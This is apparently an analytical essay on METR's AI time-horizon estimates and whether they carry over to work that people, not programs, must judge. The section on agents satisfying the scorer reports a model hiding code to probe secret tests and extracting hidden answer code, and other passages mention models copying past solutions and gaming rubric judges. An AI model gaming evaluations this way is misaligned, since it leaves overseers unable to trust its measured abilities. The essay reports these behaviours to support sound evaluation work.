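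Agents' results on the messier tasks also improved, which is evidence against a simple version of the objection to time horizons. If agents had been improving only on neat exercises, those results should have stayed roughly flat.

The comparison is less informative about doubling times because it uses success rates instead of horizons. Equal gains in success can correspond to different gains in horizon. For an agent with β = 0.6 on a fixed set of tasks, a 40-point gain takes 3.7 doublings of the horizon from 10% to 50%, 3.0 from 40% to 80%, and 4.6 from 55% to 95%. With the messier group starting at 10%, the horizon on the cleaner group could have grown either more slowly or more quickly than on the messier group, depending on the cleaner group's starting success rate.

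There is also little data on long, messy tasks. On the seven eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, o3 and o4-mini, both released in 2025, succeeded 40% and 27% of the time, while no earlier model succeeded more than 11% of the time. These results show progress, but they are not enough to estimate a doubling time, let alone compare messier tasks with cleaner ones. Data from models before 2023 does not help, because those models solved none of the messier tasks.

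The small number of tasks also affects the overall trend. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique written when Claude Opus 4.5 was new, counts only 14 tasks in the length range most relevant to models' horizons at the time. If these were split evenly by messiness, each group would have seven tasks, and one extra success would raise a group's success rate by 14 percentage points. METR (2026), in a March note on modelling assumptions, considers the choice of tasks a more important source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and their topics and messiness vary across that range. If the tasks at one length are unusually clean, a model whose horizon reaches that length will look better than it should.

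The two groups also differ less than their labels suggest. The mean score is 3.2 and the maximum is 8, so even the messier group contains nothing as messy as METR's lowest estimate for a research paper. Progress was similar on tidy and somewhat less tidy tasks. It could be just as fast on much messier work, but this experiment did not measure that.

### Work that a person has to judge

The regression cannot measure how agents do on work that a person has to judge. Although "not purely automatic scoring" is one of the 16 factors, Kwa and colleagues describe every task in the suite as automatically scorable.

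The definition allows a few exceptions, since a task can qualify if its instructions contain a rule that the scoring program does not check, such as a ban on reverse engineering. The RE-Bench task that forbids certain functions might count for this reason. But a program still computes the score, and nobody judges the quality of the work. The definition is also confusingly worded. The question is whether scoring is *not* entirely automatic, yet two of the three conditions listed under it describe automatic scoring. A rater who followed the list literally could give the point to the wrong tasks.

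A regression can estimate the effect of a factor only if some tasks have it and others do not. The results on this suite would look the same whether human judgment lowered agents' success by 40 points or had no effect.

The total score hides this problem because it gives every factor the same weight. The regression estimates one average effect from the factors that vary within the suite, and applying the result to other work requires assuming that it also holds for factors that don't vary within it. Estimating each effect separately would be more informative, but 97 tasks are too few to do so precisely for 16 factors, several of which overlap. For instance, a task that requires self-improvement will nearly always also require self-modification.

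Equal weighting also rules out interactions between factors. An agent that makes an irreversible mistake may notice it quickly if the task provides a way to check its work, but could otherwise spend hours building on the mistake. The two factors together might hurt performance more than the sum of their separate effects, but a line fitted to the total score cannot show this.

The line can give impossible predictions when extended beyond the suite's range. It lowers the predicted success rate by 8.1 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. The average task scores 3.2 and the cleanest research paper in METR's estimate scores 9, so the predicted drop between them is about 47 percentage points. An agent with a 50% success rate on average tasks would therefore have a 3% success rate on research papers that take people equally long. For a paper scoring 15, the drop is about 96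 percentage points, and the predicted success rate is −46%.

A negative success rate is impossible, so the true relationship must flatten out somewhere. Kwa and colleagues present the line only as a rough way to express the size of the effect. A logistic curve, which never goes below zero, is a natural alternative. With the same slope at the 50% point, it gives these results:

| Messiness score | Straight line | Logistic curve | Reduction in horizon (logistic, β = 0.6) |
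|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 9 | 3% | 13% | about 9 times shorter |
| 15 | −46% | 2% | about 80 times shorter |

The logistic curve's predictions are possible but not necessarily reliable. At a messiness score of 9, it predicts about four times as many successes as the straight line, and no task in the suite is messy enough to show which is closer. Both calculations also assume that human judgment has the same effect as the factors METR could measure. The level gap for research papers could be much smaller or larger than ninefold.

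### Other ratings of the same tasks

Later analyses have described the tasks without using METR's 16 factors. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty directly from which AI systems solved it. The time humans need for a task predicted this difficulty well overall. Their model divides the remaining differences into a part shared by tasks in the same family and a part specific to each task, but it does not identify what makes a family hard. Messiness and subject matter are two possible explanations.

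Kwa and colleagues also found that different models' success rates on individual tasks had an average correlation of 0.71, which fell to 0.38 after allowing for task length. Some tasks are therefore harder for many models than their length suggests, and the differences that length doesn't explain are probably not only noise in individual runs.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its models' horizons by training on many machine learning and cybersecurity problems, because these topics matter so much in the suite. If companies do this, a task's resemblance to the training data could affect success more than its messiness does. The messiness score does not measure that resemblance, although its "novel situation" factor may capture a little of it.

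Some observers had suggested that agents are especially strong on software tasks where they can easily check their progress and do not need new ideas. In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's task data tested this idea along with many others. The researcher placed GPT-5.4 inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate about 25 yes-or-no properties. These included whether the agent could check its score, whether it could easily recover from mistakes, whether known methods were enough, and whether the task resembled typical training tasks.

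The researcher then compared these ratings with the difference between the observed success rate and the rate predicted from how long the task takes humans, averaged over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5. After trying the method on a small subset, the researcher committed to the three most promising properties before running the analysis on the full set. One was whether a task offered easily obtained feedback and required no new ideas. Another was whether an agent could solve the task by improving its work step by step with known methods, or the solution was obvious from the start.

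All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction. Among the other properties, only "known methods are enough" had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and only narrowly, on one of three measures. The researcher still believes that agents' abilities are very uneven, but concluded that simple, measurable task properties may not explain the unevenness well.

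The later study's null result seems to conflict with the clear effect of messiness in METR's regression, but the two analyses differ in several ways. METR used human raters, added up 16 properties chosen because they seemed likely to matter, and studied older models. The later study mostly tested properties one at a time, and its models could solve most of the suite, which left fewer failures to explain. Kwa and colleagues had warned that messiness would predict less well for later models, but the null result does not confirm this, because the two studies used different properties.

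GPT-5.4's ratings may have been poor, since the researcher checked only a limited number by hand. A run in which a model cheats scores zero, even if the model could have solved the task honestly, which can hide a real pattern. The researcher also suspects that the unevenness is stronger outside the suite. A program can score every task in both analyses, so even perfect ratings could not have shown whether agents do worse when a person has to judge the result.

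## The same work graded by tests and by people

METR's messiness regression compared different tasks under one kind of scoring. Measuring the grading effect requires keeping the task and the submitted work fixed and changing only the grader. If a bug fix passes the tests but the person responsible for the code would send it back, the choice of tasks cannot explain the disagreement. The selection effect concerns work that neither the tests nor a person grades.

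Open-source software suits this comparison because proposed changes are already checked by both tests and people. When a developer submits a change, called a pull request, the project's tests run on it automatically, and a maintainer responsible for the code reads it and decides whether to merge it.

### Eighteen issues from two projects

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 15 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python project with 100,000 lines. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR chose only issues whose human authors had also written unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour of the code.

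Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a basic scaffold, without seeing the tests. It passed all the tests for an issue in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed one random run for each of 15 issues and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of the 15 without substantial extra work.

Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests, so the like-for-like comparison is 27% against zero. The reviewers looked for five kinds of defect:

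| Defect | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these defects. One issue called for a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. Claude's version worked and passed the maintainers' 26 tests, but it reimplemented counting code already in the library, added unnecessary type checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

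Another issue asked for a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. Claude's version returned the list and skipped empty positions, while the maintainer's returned nothing and processed empty positions like any other. The instructions did not specify either behavior, and the tests did not check them.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. A maintainer who started from a passing submission would therefore still have to review it and do about a third of the original work. The estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and they do not follow the test results closely. One Hypothesis submission that failed two tests needed an estimated 20 minutes of repair, while the list function, whose core was correct, needed 30.

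The result is weaker evidence than "none out of 15" sounds, because only four submissions passed the tests. With so few, a true acceptance rate as high as 60% could still produce zero acceptances by chance. METR also tested only one model, on two mature projects with strict standards. In the prompt, METR told the agent to run any style checks and include its testing code but did not mention documentation, so a better prompt might have removed some of the defects.

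### Maintainers as judges

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written submissions, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The submissions covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written a change. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

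The reviewers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the reviewers' decisions and divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose submissions maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores from tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. Without the correction, the average difference was 35 points.

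The correction is uncertain. A sample of 47 changes is compatible with a true acceptance rate between about 54% and 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Reviewers may also have recognised some human changes, since these were already part of their projects. If so, the measured acceptance rate of 68% is too high, and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

METR also tried a more lenient criterion, passing any submission that the reviewer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes passed, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores, so minor flaws are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some rejected submissions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

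The March acceptance rate is much higher than August's rate of zero, but the changes were also much smaller. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average in the March sample, compared with more than 500 in August. The August reviewers also counted missing tests as a defect. In both studies the agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers usually can. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing mergeable work.

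The kind of failure changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing submissions did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from broken code to working but badly written code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably worse than the Anthropic models.

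It is much less clear whether the gap grew. Maintainers' adjusted scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores for Sphinx and pytest, but faster for scikit-learn.

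### What rejections do to a horizon

METR also fitted time horizons to the two sets of judgments, using the benchmark's existing estimates of how long each issue takes a person:

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
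| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For the newest model, the level gap is a factor of six or seven. A simple extension of the curve introduced earlier shows how a moderate rejection rate can have such a large effect. Suppose maintainers accept a share q of the submissions that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. The agent's new 50% horizon is then the task length t that solves

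q · σ((log h − log t) · β) = 0.5

where h is the horizon by tests. With β = 0.6, the horizon shrinks by a factor of 1.3 if maintainers accept 90% of passing submissions, 2.2 if they accept 75%, and 6.4 if they accept 60%. If they accept half or fewer, the agent has no 50% horizon at all, because its success rate stays below 50% even on the shortest tasks.

The shrinkage does not depend on h, so a constant acceptance rate would produce a level gap and leave the doubling time unchanged. A slope gap would appear if maintainers accepted a smaller share of long submissions than of short ones, or if the share they accepted changed from one generation of models to the next.

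METR's estimates are too imprecise to show whether either of these happened. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months, and METR warns against drawing any conclusion about the trend. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so several of the horizons are extrapolations.

The size of the level gap also depends on the noise correction. METR appears to have fitted these horizons to the maintainers' raw decisions, under which even the human changes would succeed only 68% of the time, so an adjusted score of 50% corresponds to a raw score of 34%. With β = 0.6, measuring the maintainers' horizon at a raw score of 34% instead of 50% would lengthen it by a factor of 2.1, from 8 minutes to about 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The level gap would then be about a factor of three.

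### Issues that nobody filtered for tests

Kwa and colleagues ran three models released in 2024 on five recent issues from an internal METR repository, without requiring the issues to be automatically checkable. They split one issue in two because it described separate pieces of work. Maintainers graded the results on the four-step scale described earlier, where a score of 0.75 or 1 meant the team could merge the work.

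| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Reweight runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split issue, first part | 235 min | not measured | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split issue, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Fifth issue in the sample | 20 min | not measured | 0 | 0 | 0 |
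| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The models' scores were either fairly good or close to zero. Three issues took a maintainer five minutes each, but the best average score ranged from 0.02 on one issue to 1 on another. Kwa and colleagues observed that the models knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase. The contractors often had to look up the tools.

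The earlier estimate that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers is based on four issues, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. The estimate also compares work of unequal quality. The contractor who spent 113 minutes on the reweighting issue scored 0.25, so a mergeable solution would have taken longer.

METR measures most human times with people new to the code, so o1's horizon of about 39 minutes corresponds to 2 to 8 minutes of work for somebody who knows it. If the ratio is similar for longer tasks and other code, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would become about 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

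If the ratio were the same for tasks of every length, it would not affect the doubling time. But in the experiment, the 20-minute issue has the lowest ratio, about 5.7, while the three five-minute issues have ratios from 14 to 19. An outsider has to learn the codebase once, and the time this takes may be a smaller share of a longer task. If the ratio generally falls as tasks get longer, horizons measured in maintainers' time grow faster than the published ones. Four issues are too few to establish this, and on large projects outsiders' lack of knowledge may keep causing delays.

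The ratio also complicates METR's interpretation of its August study. METR noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% success rate on issues averaging 1.3 hours was similar to its 50% success rate on one-hour tasks in the main suite, and concluded that the core of the issues was no harder than HCAST tasks of about an hour. But the 1.3 hours were maintainers' time. An outsider who took 5 to 18 times as long would need 6.5 to 23 hours, and an agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would succeed at such tasks 6 to 17% of the time. The observed 38% may exceed this estimate because outsiders lose less time in well-documented public projects, or because the agent could imitate the many similar functions in stdlib-js.

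### Tests that reject sound work

Tests can also be stricter than people. In the March study, METR counted every submission that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject. It checked this assumption on a non-random sample of 31 failing submissions covering 27 issues and found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests.

Errors of this kind are much more common among the problems that are hardest for models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems (about 82) had serious flaws in their tests or description. These flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

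In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem described a single missing root in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three issues.

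A maintainer might still reject some of the solutions that these tests wrongly reject, because working code can be badly written. Removing every flawed test would therefore raise the scores from tests more than the scores from maintainers.

Flawed tests also affect strong models more than weak ones, because strong models lose credit for solutions that work, while weak models would fail most of the hard problems under any test. This makes progress look slower than it is, unless the models have memorised the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced that parameter.

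OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review found flaws in 27.4% of tasks, and human engineers found them in 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the automated review did so in 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

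The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks.

### Agents that satisfy the scorer without doing the task

An agent that copies a solution can earn full marks from an automated grader, while a person who saw how the agent got it would give no credit. METR calls this kind of reward hacking "cheating". In June 2026, how METR treated such runs determined the result of an evaluation.

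METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had measured with the same type of scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted such runs:

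| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress.

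Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives full credit for tasks it may have been unable to solve. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. That may well be right, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it is not new evidence for the trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that it did not change its conclusions in response.

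Cheating could also distort the slope. If newer models are better at finding weaknesses in the test environment and reviewers miss some of the cases, the recorded horizons will grow faster than the models' ability to do the work. If reviewers catch every case and count it as a failure, a model that cheats more will seem less capable than it is. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so part of the difference between two models may come from the evaluation setup.

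### Work that never had tests

METR compared tests with reviewers only on issues that already had tests. It selected for this in August, and every SWE-bench problem has tests by design. METR acknowledges that such issues may be more clearly scoped than ordinary ones, because a vague request is hard to turn into many explicit tests. The experiment on METR's own code was not limited to such issues, but it had no test scores to compare with the maintainers' grades.

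The gap could be larger on the excluded work. In August, agents did worst on the parts of the job that the tests did not cover, such as documentation. Some work, such as the request to write comments in ten files, consists entirely of such parts.

The gap could also be smaller for other kinds of work. Large open-source projects have unusually strict rules about style, documentation and test coverage because hundreds of people contribute to them. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon, or a short summary for a colleague, may accept work that a scikit-learn maintainer would send back.

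More reviews of SWE-bench submissions would not settle this. When work has no automatic test, researchers cannot compare a reviewer's judgment with a test result, so they can only measure how often people accept the work. The tasks they use will differ from METR's suite in subject, length and context as well as in grading method.

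## Whether the doubling trend should carry over

METR's chart contains no work that a person has to judge, so anybody who applies its doubling time to such work is making an inference:

1. The time horizon on tasks that a program can check has really been doubling every few months.
2. Work that no program can check also has a meaningful time horizon.
3. The level gap between the two horizons is stable.
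4. Therefore, the horizon on uncheckable work doubles at the same rate.

The conclusion follows, but only because the premise about the level gap nearly restates it. The ratio between two horizons stays constant only if both grow equally fast. If the gap is growing, the rates subtract:

1/D_u = 1/D_c − 1/D_g

D_c, D_u and D_g are the doubling times for checkable work, uncheckable work and the gap between them. If the time horizon for checkable work doubles every 3.6 months and the gap doubles every 7.2 months, the horizon for uncheckable work doubles every 7.2 months.

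### What a gap costs in time

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings (log2(10)), so the recent doubling time is about 3.6 months.

If the horizon on uncheckable work is ten times shorter than on checkable work and the gap is stable, AI reaches any given horizon on uncheckable work 3.32 doublings, or 12 months, later. A hundredfold gap would make the delay 24 months. Naam, who thinks the chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, accepts this part of the arithmetic and notes that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings.

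The delay is much longer if the time horizon on uncheckable work doubles every 7.2 months, which is close to the rate before 2024. In two years, the horizon would double 6.7 times on checkable work and 3.3 times on uncheckable work, so a tenfold gap would become a hundredfold one. The table shows the wait for three milestones, starting from horizons of 16 hours on checkable work and 1.6 hours on uncheckable work.

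| Milestone | Checkable work | Uncheckable work, stable gap | Uncheckable work, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 25 months | 37 months | 74 months |

A slope gap of this size would widen the level gap by a factor of 1.8 in six months and 3.2 in a year. In its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Even if evaluators measured both kinds of work with the same method, they would probably need more than a year of data to tell a growing gap from a stable one.

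### How firm the trend is on checkable tasks

In the January note, METR defends the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, more firmly than any other result. Its tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings, so an error in human times that grows with task length would change the slope only slightly. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks and half of what they should be for the longest, the tasks would actually span 14.3 doublings, and the true doubling time would be 7% shorter.

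The same error has a larger effect when the trend covers fewer doublings. A time horizon that grows from one hour to eight hours doubles only three times, and a fourth doubling in the same period would shorten the doubling time by a quarter. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The seven-month trend is therefore better established than the 3.6-month one, and anyone forecasting progress on uncheckable work has to specify which trend they are extending.

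### Work without a time horizon

A time horizon is useful only if agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. β describes how steep that decline is. In its work on other domains, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At β = 0.25, an agent's 80% horizon would be 47 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and small errors in the success rate would greatly change either horizon.

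Questions about videos failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video. METR suspects that a longer video does not add steps to the task, because the question stays the same length. A person can also skip through the video, so its length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer.

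SWE-Lancer is more surprising. It consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and a job's price should reasonably approximate the hours an engineer needs. Yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to price. The METR researcher who wrote the January note still does not know why.

This result does not prove that SWE-Lancer lacks a time horizon, because a task's price may not reflect how long it takes. A client might pay a lot for a quick fix to an urgent problem. But SWE-Lancer consists of software work similar to what METR's own suite covers. If the link between effort and difficulty can disappear there, it could also disappear in management or teaching.

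Uncheckable work probably includes some tasks that get harder as they get longer and some that don't. Each additional part of a legal brief is another chance to make a serious mistake, so longer briefs should be harder for agents. An editor's decision about whether to publish a leaked document may take an hour or a week, depending on how many people the editor consults, and the one-week decision isn't necessarily harder. For decisions like this, there is no doubling time to measure, and evaluators would learn more from the success rate.

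The definition of a time horizon also becomes unclear for very long work. Every task in METR's suite is self-contained, whereas people usually collaborate on projects that last for months. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The suite has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so METR says there is no right interpretation.

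Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, argues that using human time to measure task difficulty is a flawed premise. This is too strong for METR's own tasks, because human time predicts fairly well which of them AI systems fail. Outside software, researchers have to test this relationship in each field before using it.

### Similar growth in other domains

The main argument for a stable gap is that AI systems seem to have something like general ability. Models that succeed at one kind of task tend to succeed at others, as the correlations in METR's suite showed. Naam also cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

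A correlation cannot show that two horizons grow at the same rate, though. If the horizon on uncheckable work doubled once for every two doublings on checkable work, the logarithms of the two horizons would be perfectly correlated, but the uncheckable horizon would be growing at half the rate. Progress can also start at different times on different tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that a forecaster in 2013 might have predicted speech recognition scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

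Direct comparisons of growth rates are more useful. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from published results on nine benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and β. For these benchmarks, METR assumed β = 0.6, the average in its own suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take people 4 minutes, half take 16 minutes, and an agent scores 80%. With β = 0.6, its horizon is about 45 minutes. If the true β were 1.2, the same score would mean a horizon of 23 minutes. METR tested the method on its own suite, where it already had horizon estimates, and most of the new estimates were within 25% of the originals.

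| Domain | 50% time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time | How success is determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | Tests and answer keys |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Mostly scripts that check the result |
| Tesla self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months | Time between failures |
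| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Mostly multiple choice |

Computer use is the best available example of a large gap in time horizons despite similar growth rates. Its horizon was about 50 times shorter than in software and mathematics, but it was growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. This lag is consistent with the factor of 50, which is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. The horizon estimate is rough because one of the two benchmarks, OSWorld, published only overall scores.

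A gap may also close. OSWorld reports that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. If one weakness causes most of a gap, fixing it could make the time horizon grow faster than the trend for a while. METR says it has too few domains with short horizons to know whether they will catch up or stagnate, and the same uncertainty applies to judgment.

Self-driving is the exception on the slow side. Its time horizon doubles 0.6 times a year, compared with about three times for software. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons would grow roughly fivefold every year. Self-driving is the only domain for which METR did not use a benchmark. But driving differs from office work in hardware, safety requirements and training methods, so the slow growth may be unrelated to how success is checked.

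The larger problem is that the benchmarks vary by subject but hardly at all by checkability. A program can check the answers in both a mathematics contest and a programming contest, so similar growth in the two is evidence that the trend extends to other checkable work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks barely cover.

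METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and that it does not know whether time horizons on benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or grow at different rates. It also suspects that benchmark developers choose areas where they expect progress soon. According to the January note, METR's own staff mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. Areas where nobody expects progress are less likely to get a benchmark, so averages over existing benchmarks will make progress look more uniform than it is.

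Despite these limits, METR suggested that AI systems could reach horizons of days to weeks within five years, even in domains where at the time they could replace people only for seconds to minutes. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Over five years, a two-minute horizon grows to about 1,100 hours, or 27 working weeks, if it doubles every four months, but to only 11 hours if it doubles every 7.2 months.

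### Training and testing with the same kind of reward

AI companies increasingly train models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. After many rounds on many tasks, the model gets better at producing work that such programs accept.

This procedure and METR's suite both need tasks that can run repeatedly from the same starting point and a program that scores them cheaply. METR concluded in its January note that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To build gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance, METR would therefore have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which it said is hard.

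The researcher Jason Wei wrote in a July 2025 essay that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, a general idea he called the "verifier's law." By Wei's definition, a task is highly verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, each solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. A sudoku solution is easy to verify, while an essay full of doubtful factual claims is hard to verify because checking the claims may take longer than writing them.

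Wei's law is a generalisation from experience, not a fitted curve, and it contains no claim about doubling times. It is compatible with a constant handicap for uncheckable work. For time horizons to double more slowly on uncheckable work, training on checkable rewards would have to provide a growing share of all progress, and its benefits would have to stay mostly within checkable work.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. This forecast assumes that the expansion of reinforcement learning was an important cause of the fast growth since 2024. If that is right, the expansion may also have sped up progress on the measured tasks more than progress on other work.

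Time horizons doubled about 1.67 times a year before 2024 and have recently doubled about 3.33 times a year. Suppose that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the entire speedup, and that a share s of its benefit spreads to uncheckable work. The time horizon for uncheckable work would then double 1.67 + 1.67s times a year.

| Share of the benefit that spreads | Doubling time for uncheckable work | Widening of the gap in two years |
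|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 months | None |
| Half | 4.8 months | 3.2 times |
| None | 7.2 months | 10 times |

The assumption that reinforcement learning was the only cause is extreme, since companies also improved their models in other ways after 2024. If reinforcement learning played a smaller role, every gap in the table would shrink.

Some critics make the narrower claim that companies train on tasks much like those in METR's suite. *How to game the METR plot*, the critique discussed earlier, explains how a company could benefit from doing so but does not show that any company did. The shared bias could arise without any intent to influence METR's results. Coding and cybersecurity tasks are valuable to customers and easy to score, so even a company that had never seen METR's chart would have good reasons to train on them.

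### Whether the benefits spread

Besides using tests and answer keys, companies can have experts write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A second model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. For a medical question, the criteria might include asking about current medicines and recommending urgent care for certain symptoms. Researchers at Scale AI reported in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that this kind of training worked better in medicine than asking a model judge for one overall rating.

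Rubrics weaken the claim that reinforcement learning works only where a program can judge the result on its own, but they have two limits. The model in training may learn to get higher scores from the judge without improving the work, just as agents exploit flawed tests. The expert also has to know in advance what a good answer contains. That is feasible for common medical questions, but much less so for choosing a research project, where the outcome may take years to become clear.

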